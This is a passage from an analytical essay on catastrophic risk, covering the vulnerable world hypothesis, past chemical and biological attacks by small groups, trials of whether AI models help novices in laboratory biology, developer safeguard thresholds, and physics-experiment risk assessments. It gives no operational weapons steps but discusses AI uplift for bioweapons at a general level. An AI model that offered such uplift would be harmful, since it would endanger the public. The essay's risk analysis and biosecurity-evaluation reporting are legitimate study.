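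Motives can also be correlated. Suppose that in nine years out of ten none of a million holders is tempted, while in the tenth, perhaps during a war, each has a one-in-100,000 chance of attacking. Each holder's average chance is still one in a million per year, but the yearly chance of at least one attack falls from 63% to 10%. In the bad year, however, there would probably be around ten attacks. Correlation is therefore better if a single attack is enough to end civilisation, and may be worse if civilisation could survive one but not ten. It affects the other danger too, since a few holders who conspire provide little more protection than one.

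The number of holders can change p. When a first strike is safe, for example, each rival gives the other a reason to attack. The first few holders may also be the most carefully chosen, so p is tiny for them and rises as access spreads to people nobody has vetted.

The single number p also includes the effect of defences. A holder causes a catastrophe only if he tries, is competent enough, and gets past the defences. If one holder in 10,000 tries each year, one attempt in ten is competent, and defences stop 90% of competent attacks, p is one in a million. Defences that stopped 99% would make p ten times smaller, and the formula would then allow about three times as many holders at about a third of the total risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) multiplies similar chains of factors for catastrophic terrorism to find which factors matter most and to get a rough sense of scale,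 not to give precise estimates.

Sotos counts defence in E instead, because someone whose weapon no longer works has stopped being a holder. He doesn't expect defence to be easy. Each new germ may need its own remedy, and influenza A alone has about 880 million possible variants that differ in just two letters of its genetic code, though only a small fraction of them would behave differently. Doctors would have to detect an outbreak, then develop, test and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease took hold, and governments would have to decide in time to use them. A vaccine that doesn't work against a new strain also fails against every holder of that strain at once, so multiplying by an average success rate can make the protection look more dependable than it is.

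### Doubts about the hypothesis

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, admires Bostrom's work but is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that many people say individuals can do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but that he had not yet seen a data series showing this for any of them.

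Hanson's post also quotes two people who had looked for such a trend. The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that someone working alone can't kill more people today than they could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, plotted an index of the lethality of weapons. The index rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. One reader replied that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build.

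This is good evidence against the claim that every new technology makes lone killers deadlier. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose hypothesis needs only one exception. A germ could be that exception because it copies itself, so its killing power doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. But needing only one exception also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because however many harmless technologies people discover, a catastrophic one might always remain.

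Other critics question how many people would or could use such a weapon. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that continued technological development is not guaranteed. Bostrom would agree that few people want this, but he argues that a few are enough once millions have the means. The doubt about how many people have the means seems stronger. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, published in 2014, lists as one of its field's "myths" the idea that do-it-yourself biologists could supply bioterrorists with the knowledge and tools they need. If making a dangerous germ takes skills that few people have, the number of holders is far below Sotos's 180,000. AI could weaken this objection if it can teach those skills.

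Many objections to the hypothesis are actually objections to the surveillance and global government that Bostrom discusses as responses. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the same forum, points out that critics often misread Bostrom, who considers mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology appears. This is fair, but Bostrom also warns that there might be only hours or days to respond, which is a reason to at least build the surveillance systems beforehand.

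Hanson criticises Bostrom for discussing almost none of the downsides of stronger government. Bostrom says they are already well known, but Hanson thinks the distant future may hold new downsides as well as new benefits. He has worried that a world government might decay, choose to destroy civilisation, or forbid people to settle other planets. *Beware Competent World Govt* adds a worse possibility, that a world government might be good at achieving bad goals. Hanson also fears that extreme cases make bad law, because it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more government would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause.

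## What small groups have tried, and why most failed

This arithmetic depends on p, the chance that a given holder causes a catastrophe. The closest thing to evidence about p is the short record of small groups that have tried to kill with chemical or biological weapons. Philipp Bleek's *CNS Issue Brief*, a summary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, counts only two known attempts by anyone other than a government to make and spread airborne biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, made one, and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001 were the other. South Africa's secret weapons programme is also relevant because very few people controlled it, even though it was a government's.

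### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in the 1980s and taught that a coming war would destroy most of the world but spare his followers. By 1995 the cult had roughly 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. It collected its members' savings and ran businesses. Estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to about a billion. Several of its leaders had studied science or medicine at Japan's best universities.

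Asahara and 24 of his Aum Shinrikyo followers ran for parliament in February 1990, and all lost. *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, published in The Strategist, attributes the group's turn to violence to this defeat, although members had already murdered a lawyer who opposed the cult, along with his wife and baby son. The cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and carried out biological attacks that nobody noticed. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood, where residents complained about the smell but no one fell ill.

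The cult's chemists were more successful. In June 1994 members killed eight people by releasing the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. In March 1995, when Asahara expected a police raid, they attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives the toll as thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. The police raided the cult two days after the attack, and Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

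Aum Shinrikyo was a rich, educated group that hoped for the end of the world, but its weapons killed only a little over twenty people. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) tried to explain why, using interviews with members, some on death row. They found that Asahara's absolute authority made it easy to start weapons projects but hard to assess them honestly. The threat of police action also disrupted the work, though the police were remarkably slow to investigate. Bleek adds that repeated failure didn't discourage the cult, so it might well have got further with more time.

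### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom the government later cleared and paid millions of dollars. In 2008 prosecutors were preparing to charge Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's main biodefence laboratory, when he killed himself. The Justice Department closed the case two years later and concluded that Ivins had acted alone.

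Investigators argued that the anthrax in the letters came from a flask in Ivins's care, and that he had spent unusual hours alone in his laboratory before the letters went out. They also thought he had a motive, because his work on an anthrax vaccine was in trouble and a scare would show how badly the country needed it. A National Academies committee, which the FBI had asked to check the science, reported in February 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask but didn't prove the link, and that science alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not review the rest of the evidence or say whether Ivins was guilty, and no court has tested the case because he never stood trial. The FBI is probably right that the attacker was an insider, since it is hard to see who else had both the skill and the access, but its case against Ivins is less certain.

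Whoever sent the anthrax letters seems to have held back. The September letters told the reader to take penicillin, and the October ones, to the senators, said outright that the sender had anthrax. These warnings fit someone who wanted to cause alarm more than death. Fear of arrest may also restrain insiders, since investigators can list everyone with access, though they may still struggle to identify the right person on that list. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* relays a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that the country is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next attack.

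### Project Coast

The South African military began Project Coast in 1981, under the apartheid government. The project's official purpose was to defend South African troops against chemical weapons they might face in Angola. Wouter Basson, an army doctor of about thirty, headed it under the supervision of a small committee of senior officers. Much of the research took place in front companies.

In 1998 scientists from the programme told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes, that the programme had also supplied poisons for assassinations. Some described research into secretly reducing the fertility of Black South Africans, but it never produced anything usable. Prosecutors accused Basson of fraud, drug offences and involvement in the murder of about 200 prisoners. A judge acquitted him of all charges in 2002, so the number of people the programme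 killed remains in dispute.

Secrecy made these crimes possible because hardly anybody outside the programme could object to the work. It also seems to have made the programme less effective, since few people inside it could judge the work's quality. The commission criticised senior commanders for approving large sums for activities they didn't understand.

Basson and his superiors had a state's money and protection, yet they never attempted mass killing by disease. Incompetence may be one reason. Another is probably that the white minority employed millions of Black workers and lived close to them, so an epidemic would have threatened its own households and economy. The government also hoped to survive, and an atrocity on that scale would have ended whatever foreign tolerance it still had.

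### Access and restraint

Outsiders such as Aum tend to have the weakest restraints and the poorest access. They have to buy equipment and recruit experts while hiding from the police. An insider already has the training, the laboratory and a legitimate reason to be there, and needs no accomplices. Amodei observed that having a lot to lose usually holds such a person back. A ruling elite can make its programme legal and has little to fear from its own police, but it risks losing the country it rules.

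AI would help these groups in different ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors would mainly get information and help with problems, but would still lack the skill to do the physical work. Organised groups could do more with the same advice because they can pool skills and equipment. Insiders can get around the checks that stop other people. States already know a great deal, so AI might improve their abilities only slightly in relative terms, but a slight improvement to a large programme could be more dangerous than a huge improvement in what a lone actor can do.

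This suggests that untrained loners get too much attention. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. The scientists may have had innocent purposes, since much legitimate biology looks similar. But a trained scientist is better able than a novice to use good advice and recognize bad advice.

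### Why money and degrees weren't enough

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but can't put into words. Someone who can ride a bicycle can't write down how to balance on one, and a beginner who read the instructions would still fall off. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

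Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could become harder to build if the people who knew how to design them retired without training successors. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares several state programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's. Even governments with thousands of scientists faced long delays, which she blames on management as much as on scientific difficulty. Secrecy separated specialists who needed to learn from one another, and political leaders interfered.

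Aum had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Danzig thought that its chemists could get a long way with training and written instructions, but CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that biology takes "a hands-on feel". A cult struggles to acquire that feel because it can't ask an outside expert why an experiment failed and tends to promote people for loyalty. Wealth doesn't necessarily help. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats the cult's projects as complex engineering, which takes funds but also patience and coordination, and Aum was short of both.

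The need for tacit knowledge is a real barrier, but only to people who lack that knowledge. Ivins already had it, and a patient person can acquire it.

### Who would want a catastrophe

The other barrier is motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who says the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it.

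Émile P. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complains that scholars of human extinction have studied weapons closely but have hardly studied the people who might use them. Torres imagines two worlds to show why those people matter. In world A, almost every citizen can get at many weapons able to destroy the world, but everyone is a peacenik. In world B, there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population has access to it, but everyone is a psychopath. World B is more dangerous in this example, even though it has fewer weapons and fewer people can get at them.

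Torres then sorts the people who might end the world into agents of *terror*, who would do it on purpose, and agents of *error*, who would do it by accident. Most terrorists and most governments belong in neither group, because their aims, such as the Irish Republican Army's aim of gaining Northern Ireland, require humanity to survive. The likelier agents of terror include religious fanatics who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, ecological extremists who want to rid the planet of people, and killers who want as many victims as possible. Torres also lists a superintelligent machine and *negative utilitarians*, who believe that morality is about minimising suffering. Some of them might reason that a world without people would have no human suffering.

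The thought experiment shows that counting weapons is not enough. But world A is safe only because Torres made every citizen peaceful. If one in a million were a psychopath, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 armed psychopaths, who are Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Torres accepts that peaceful people also make mistakes. If 500 people could each destroy civilisation and each had a 1% chance per decade of doing so by accident, civilisation would have less than a 1% chance of lasting the decade.

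Aum, an apocalyptic sect, fits Torres's typology well. Ivins and Basson don't, because the motives usually attributed to them are ordinary, such as saving a research programme or defending a regime. Torres asked who would destroy the whole world, a narrower group than the people who might kill a million.

In a Nautilus article, Torres borrows Daniel Deudney's word *omniviolence* to describe what could happen if new technology let almost anyone attack almost anyone else, anywhere and on a large scale. Torres says the ratio of killers to killed is falling. If it fell far enough, governments could no longer protect their citizens, and Thomas Hobbes considered that protection the main reason for having a state.

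The record so far doesn't show that exotic weapons reduce the number of attackers per death. Ten Aum members, including the drivers, carried out the attack on the Tokyo underground and killed between one and two people each. The anthrax letters killed five people and, if the FBI is right, were the work of one attacker. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people, or about 157 each, without any new weapon. These figures are consistent with Hanson's doubt that individuals are growing steadily more destructive. Omniviolence is better understood as a prediction, and whether it comes true depends on whether technology removes the barriers that defeated Aum.

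### Testing whether AI helps novices

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. But if tacit knowledge matters as much as its theorists say, a beginner using such a model could still fail in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far, a randomised trial that ran between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The tasks used harmless material and stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use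 the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Neither group received instruction in the techniques.

The trial's main outcome measure was success in all three core tasks. Before the trial, the researchers and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
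| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. This is no evidence that AI helped, but it is also only weak evidence that it didn't. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

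Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, though they put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. The people with AI also got further on average. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it completed the step. That is hard to dismiss entirely as luck, although the steps aren't independent of one another.

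Participants with AI became less impressed with it over the weeks, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because videos can show hand technique. More than half of those with only the internet learned to keep cells alive, a skill people usually learn from a mentor. This surprised the researchers and suggests that some tacit knowledge is easier to pick up than people assume.

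### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the novices' AI conversations and notebooks and found that the advice was often wrong, so a lack of skill does not fully explain their failures. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having passed a planning stage that needed no laboratory work. Only 29 of them had settled on a plan that could succeed, and 12 did succeed. The success rate in the hands-on part was therefore about 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original figures.

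The 29 may also have been the more capable participants, so better plans wouldn't necessarily have brought the others up to 41%. But the finding matters because better models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can teach manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. The trial also left out a lot that a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining supplies, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks together.

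Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's model or a rival's. No one tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

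AI has tended to look more helpful in written exercises. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study of 57 novices who were 4.16 times as accurate with AI on computer-based tasks. That figure is compatible with Hong's 1.4, since answering a question correctly is only part of the work.

### What developers say about their own models

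Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers a model's help with making known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released the model with extra biological safeguards.

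A company doesn't need proof that a model causes harm before installing safeguards. The largest laboratory trial found no clear effect, but it tested older models on beginners, and its wide uncertainty interval included a large benefit to attackers, which is a good reason for caution.

The company reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of its test of expert teams on harmless stand-in projects. On one project, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score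 would have changed it. The lack of a stated score is a serious gap, because a company with a product to sell chooses the test, sets the threshold and judges the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised its threshold for novel weapons during the year.

Safeguards can also fail for more mundane reasons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company left those filters off contractors' conversations for eleven months.

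Developers have begun to test whether AI could do laboratory work without a novice to carry out the steps. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest assessment includes an experiment on how much of a simulated laboratory procedure its model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. Real laboratories are messier than simulated ones, but if AI could reliably direct laboratory robots, much of the argument from tacit knowledge would no longer apply to anyone with access to the robots.

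### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees predicted on the website Long Bets that a single biological attack or accident, beginning before 2021, would cause a million casualties within six months. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an essay they wrote together, sets out their disagreement. Pinker argued that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, the odds are against it, and that mishaps, incompetence and defections usually ruin complicated plots. Rees replied that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

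Then Covid-19 killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and the two men agreed to wait. Matt Ridley reported in the *Spectator* in December 2024 that they had agreed Rees would win if, by the end of that year, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. None had done so when Ridley wrote, and he expected none to. By that rule Pinker appears to have won, though there seems to be no public record of a formal settlement.

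Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%. In *Betting men*, a letter to the magazine, Pinker (2024) accepted that winning the bet would not resolve the scientific question. Even if Rees was right about Wuhan, the disaster would have been an accident at a research institute, so we would learn little about terrorists from it.

### How much a few failures can prove

If every serious attempt at biological terrorism had a one-in-ten chance of killing a million people, the average toll would be 100,000 deaths per attempt, but two attempts would still both fall short 81% of the time. The outcomes of Aum's attacks and the anthrax letters are consistent with a risk that high. Even if the chance were one in two, both attempts would fall short a quarter of the time. Danzig and colleagues compare this to Russian roulette, where several harmless clicks don't show that the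 gun is empty.

The failures are evidence that mass killing is not easy. If money and a few science degrees had been enough in the 1990s, Aum would probably have killed thousands. Other attempts may have gone unnoticed, as Aum's did in 1990. Those attempts probably failed too, since an attack that killed a million people would be very hard to miss. Counting them would make the true success rate lower than the rate among known cases.

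Neither point applies easily to the future. Aum failed partly because it couldn't get honest expert advice without trusting more people with its secrets. A group with a good enough AI model could ask for that advice privately, as often as it liked, unless the developer or its safeguards stopped it.

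## Gambles that makers take on everyone's behalf

A small group can put everyone at risk of catastrophe without intending one, unlike Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted a catastrophe and failed to cause it. The Manhattan Project had to decide whether to take such a risk when a few physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight of them, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make hydrogen nuclei fuse. He asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy heated the surrounding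 air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, at a holiday home on a lake in Michigan. Compton later recalled that they both thought further experiments were needed to rule the danger out (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Bethe said in a 1991 interview that he had meanwhile done a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Teller later had Konopinski study the problem more thoroughly at Los Alamos.

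The best-known version of the argument is a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. It compares the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as its electrons gave off X-rays, which mostly escape because air is transparent to them. The report deliberately exaggerates the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily, and still finds that the losses always exceed the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the safety factor, falls as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, but Wiescher and Langanke say a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees.

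The report's last paragraphs are more tentative. They mention a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and describe further work as "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. Nobody had then measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure it, without telling the experimenters why, and they found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. Igniting even an ocean with twenty times the actual share of heavy hydrogen would take an explosion of about 20 million megatons.

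The test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. President Truman was about to begin negotiations at Potsdam and wanted to know whether he had a bomb, so there was pressure not to delay. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Enrico Fermi jokingly taking bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world. General Groves was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people. James Conant, a senior science administrator, briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

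Bethe said he had been completely certain that it wouldn't. He was right, and probably had good reason to be certain, because the margins were enormous. But only a handful of physicists judged the danger, and most of them were building the bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the episode for *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that they ever raised it with civilian leaders. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist outside the project, worried in 1946 that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider.

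### Compton's three in a million

The number that people usually attach to this story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for the magazine *American Weekly* in 1959. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and seems to be a slip.)

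Very probably, no one calculated this figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. In 1976 Bethe blamed Buck, who he said had completely misunderstood Compton. But when Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked him about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large.

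Kent thinks Compton probably did give the three-in-a-million figure, because he lived for another three years and never corrected the article. Washington University's *Oppenheimer* says that by then he was also retelling the story in speeches and interviews as an analogy for the arms race. The figure is therefore poor evidence of the risk at Trinity, though it may be better evidence of how much risk Compton thought he was entitled to take. Nobody asked the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 whether they accepted a three-in-a-million chance of everyone being killed, which amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths.

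### Strange matter at Brookhaven

By the late 1990s physicists were more open about such questions, though not always more careful. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start smashing gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical particle of unusual matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

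Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger and gave theoretical reasons why such particles probably can't exist or wouldn't form. They also pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If collisions of this kind made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have disappeared long ago. The groups used the survival of the Moon and the stars to calculate an upper limit on the risk.

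Kent accepted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing, but he objected to how the reviewers interpreted their limits on the risk. One group put the risk over the collider's ten-year life at less than one in 50 million and concluded that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Over that time, a one-in-50-million risk per decade would give about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The other group said a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

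Kent preferred to multiply the risk by the number of people who would die. With six billion people, a risk of one in 50 million comes to 120 deaths on average. The second group's most cautious revised limit, one in 100,000, comes to 60,000. These are upper limits, so the true figure could be far lower or zero, but a company that could promise only that its factory would kill no more than 120 bystanders on average would have trouble getting a permit. Kent calculated that the risk would have to be below one in a million billion per year to be consistent with the usual policy on radiation, even without counting future generations.

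After Kent's criticism, the second group withdrew its reassurances and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven didn't seek new authorisation on the basis of the revised paper, and in 2003 its website still linked to the original version. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposed an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it.

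That seems right as a matter of procedure. Physicists know more than anyone about whether a strangelet would form, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how many expected deaths a discovery is worth. Kent's numerical standard is harder to meet, because probably no argument could justify so much confidence.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain the difficulty. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. The argument may instead rest on a false theory, a model that leaves something out, or a slip in the arithmetic. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, and the catastrophe could happen in both cases, so the total probability is the sum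 of the two:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the report says one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in ten thousand. Then:

P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Among ten million experiments with equally good safety arguments, about 10,000 would have flawed arguments, and on average one of those 10,000 would end in catastrophe. All the experiments with sound arguments would together have only about a one in a hundred chance of causing a catastrophe. Almost all the risk therefore comes from possible mistakes in the argument, which the headline figure leaves out. In their own example, Ord and colleagues use a higher risk for a flawed argument, one in a thousand,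 which makes the total just over one in a million.

Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a hundred and one in a thousand biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. An influential analysis for RHIC needed around 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

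The cosmic-ray argument turned out to have a gap. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so they could not tell from the Earth's survival alone whether such disasters were rare or common. They corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was still tiny, less than one in a trillion per year. By then RHIC had been running for five years. Los Alamos made a more harmful mistake in 1954, when its designers overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

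Adding independent arguments can make a safety case stronger. A 2008 review of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably carry an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth and the Sun without destroying them. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of very dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments would have to fail before the black holes became dangerous. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still thought the review shouldn't settle the question.

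Very small probability estimates deserve particular suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the CERN review, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The chance that he had made a mistake somewhere was certainly larger than that, as it would be for anyone.

Ord and colleagues reject the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel out. A more serious weakness is that nobody knows how likely catastrophe is if the safety argument is flawed. Finding an error in a proof that strangelets are harmless doesn't show that they are harmful. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a risk estimate such as one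 in a billion is too confident than for producing the right one.

### Why makers may accept too much risk

Even if they estimate the risk accurately, the people running a project may accept more of it than everyone else would. Suppose an experiment would benefit an ordinary person enough to make a one-in-10,000 risk of death worthwhile, and would benefit its makers a hundred times as much, through money, fame or the pleasure of discovery. If the makers care about their own lives as much as other people do, they should be willing to accept a risk of one in a hundred. Their own deaths would be a tiny share of the loss if the experiment went wrong.

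Makers who might kill everyone have their own lives at stake, so they have more reason to be careful than a polluter who lives upwind of his factory. That should make them want an accurate estimate of the risk, but they may still get it wrong, and they won't necessarily set the same limit on risk as the public would. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that give it. Optimists are also more likely to join a risky project, and the unilateralist's curse means that the most optimistic group may decide for everyone.

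Money may matter less than this suggests, because another billion dollars adds little to the life of someone who already has several. The wish to be the person who made the discovery probably doesn't diminish in the same way.

### The odds that AI leaders give

The heads of AI companies have given estimates of risk far higher than any in the collider reviews. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. In February of that year Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, put the chance of annihilation at 20%. These off-the-cuff figures describe different outcomes, and both men may have changed their minds since. But Amodei's figure is more than 80,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

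The flawed-argument formula makes little difference here, because it matters when a safety report gives a tiny probability, and no comparable report exists for AI much more capable than people. There is also no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, since the experiment hasn't already happened billions of times in nature. The leaders' figures are guesses, which is a reasonable ground for distrusting them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them to the warnings of the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and managers had to decide anyway. The paper adds that worries about chasing absurdly small risks don't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

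If a company leader believes his own figure, why does he continue? Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Sharma and Monalisa write in an Indian Express column that he accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" and said neither company was acting responsibly. Some researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested, so he seems to have given up some of the financial gain that might otherwise have biased him. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though it doesn't show that his estimate of the danger is correct.

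### The argument from consent

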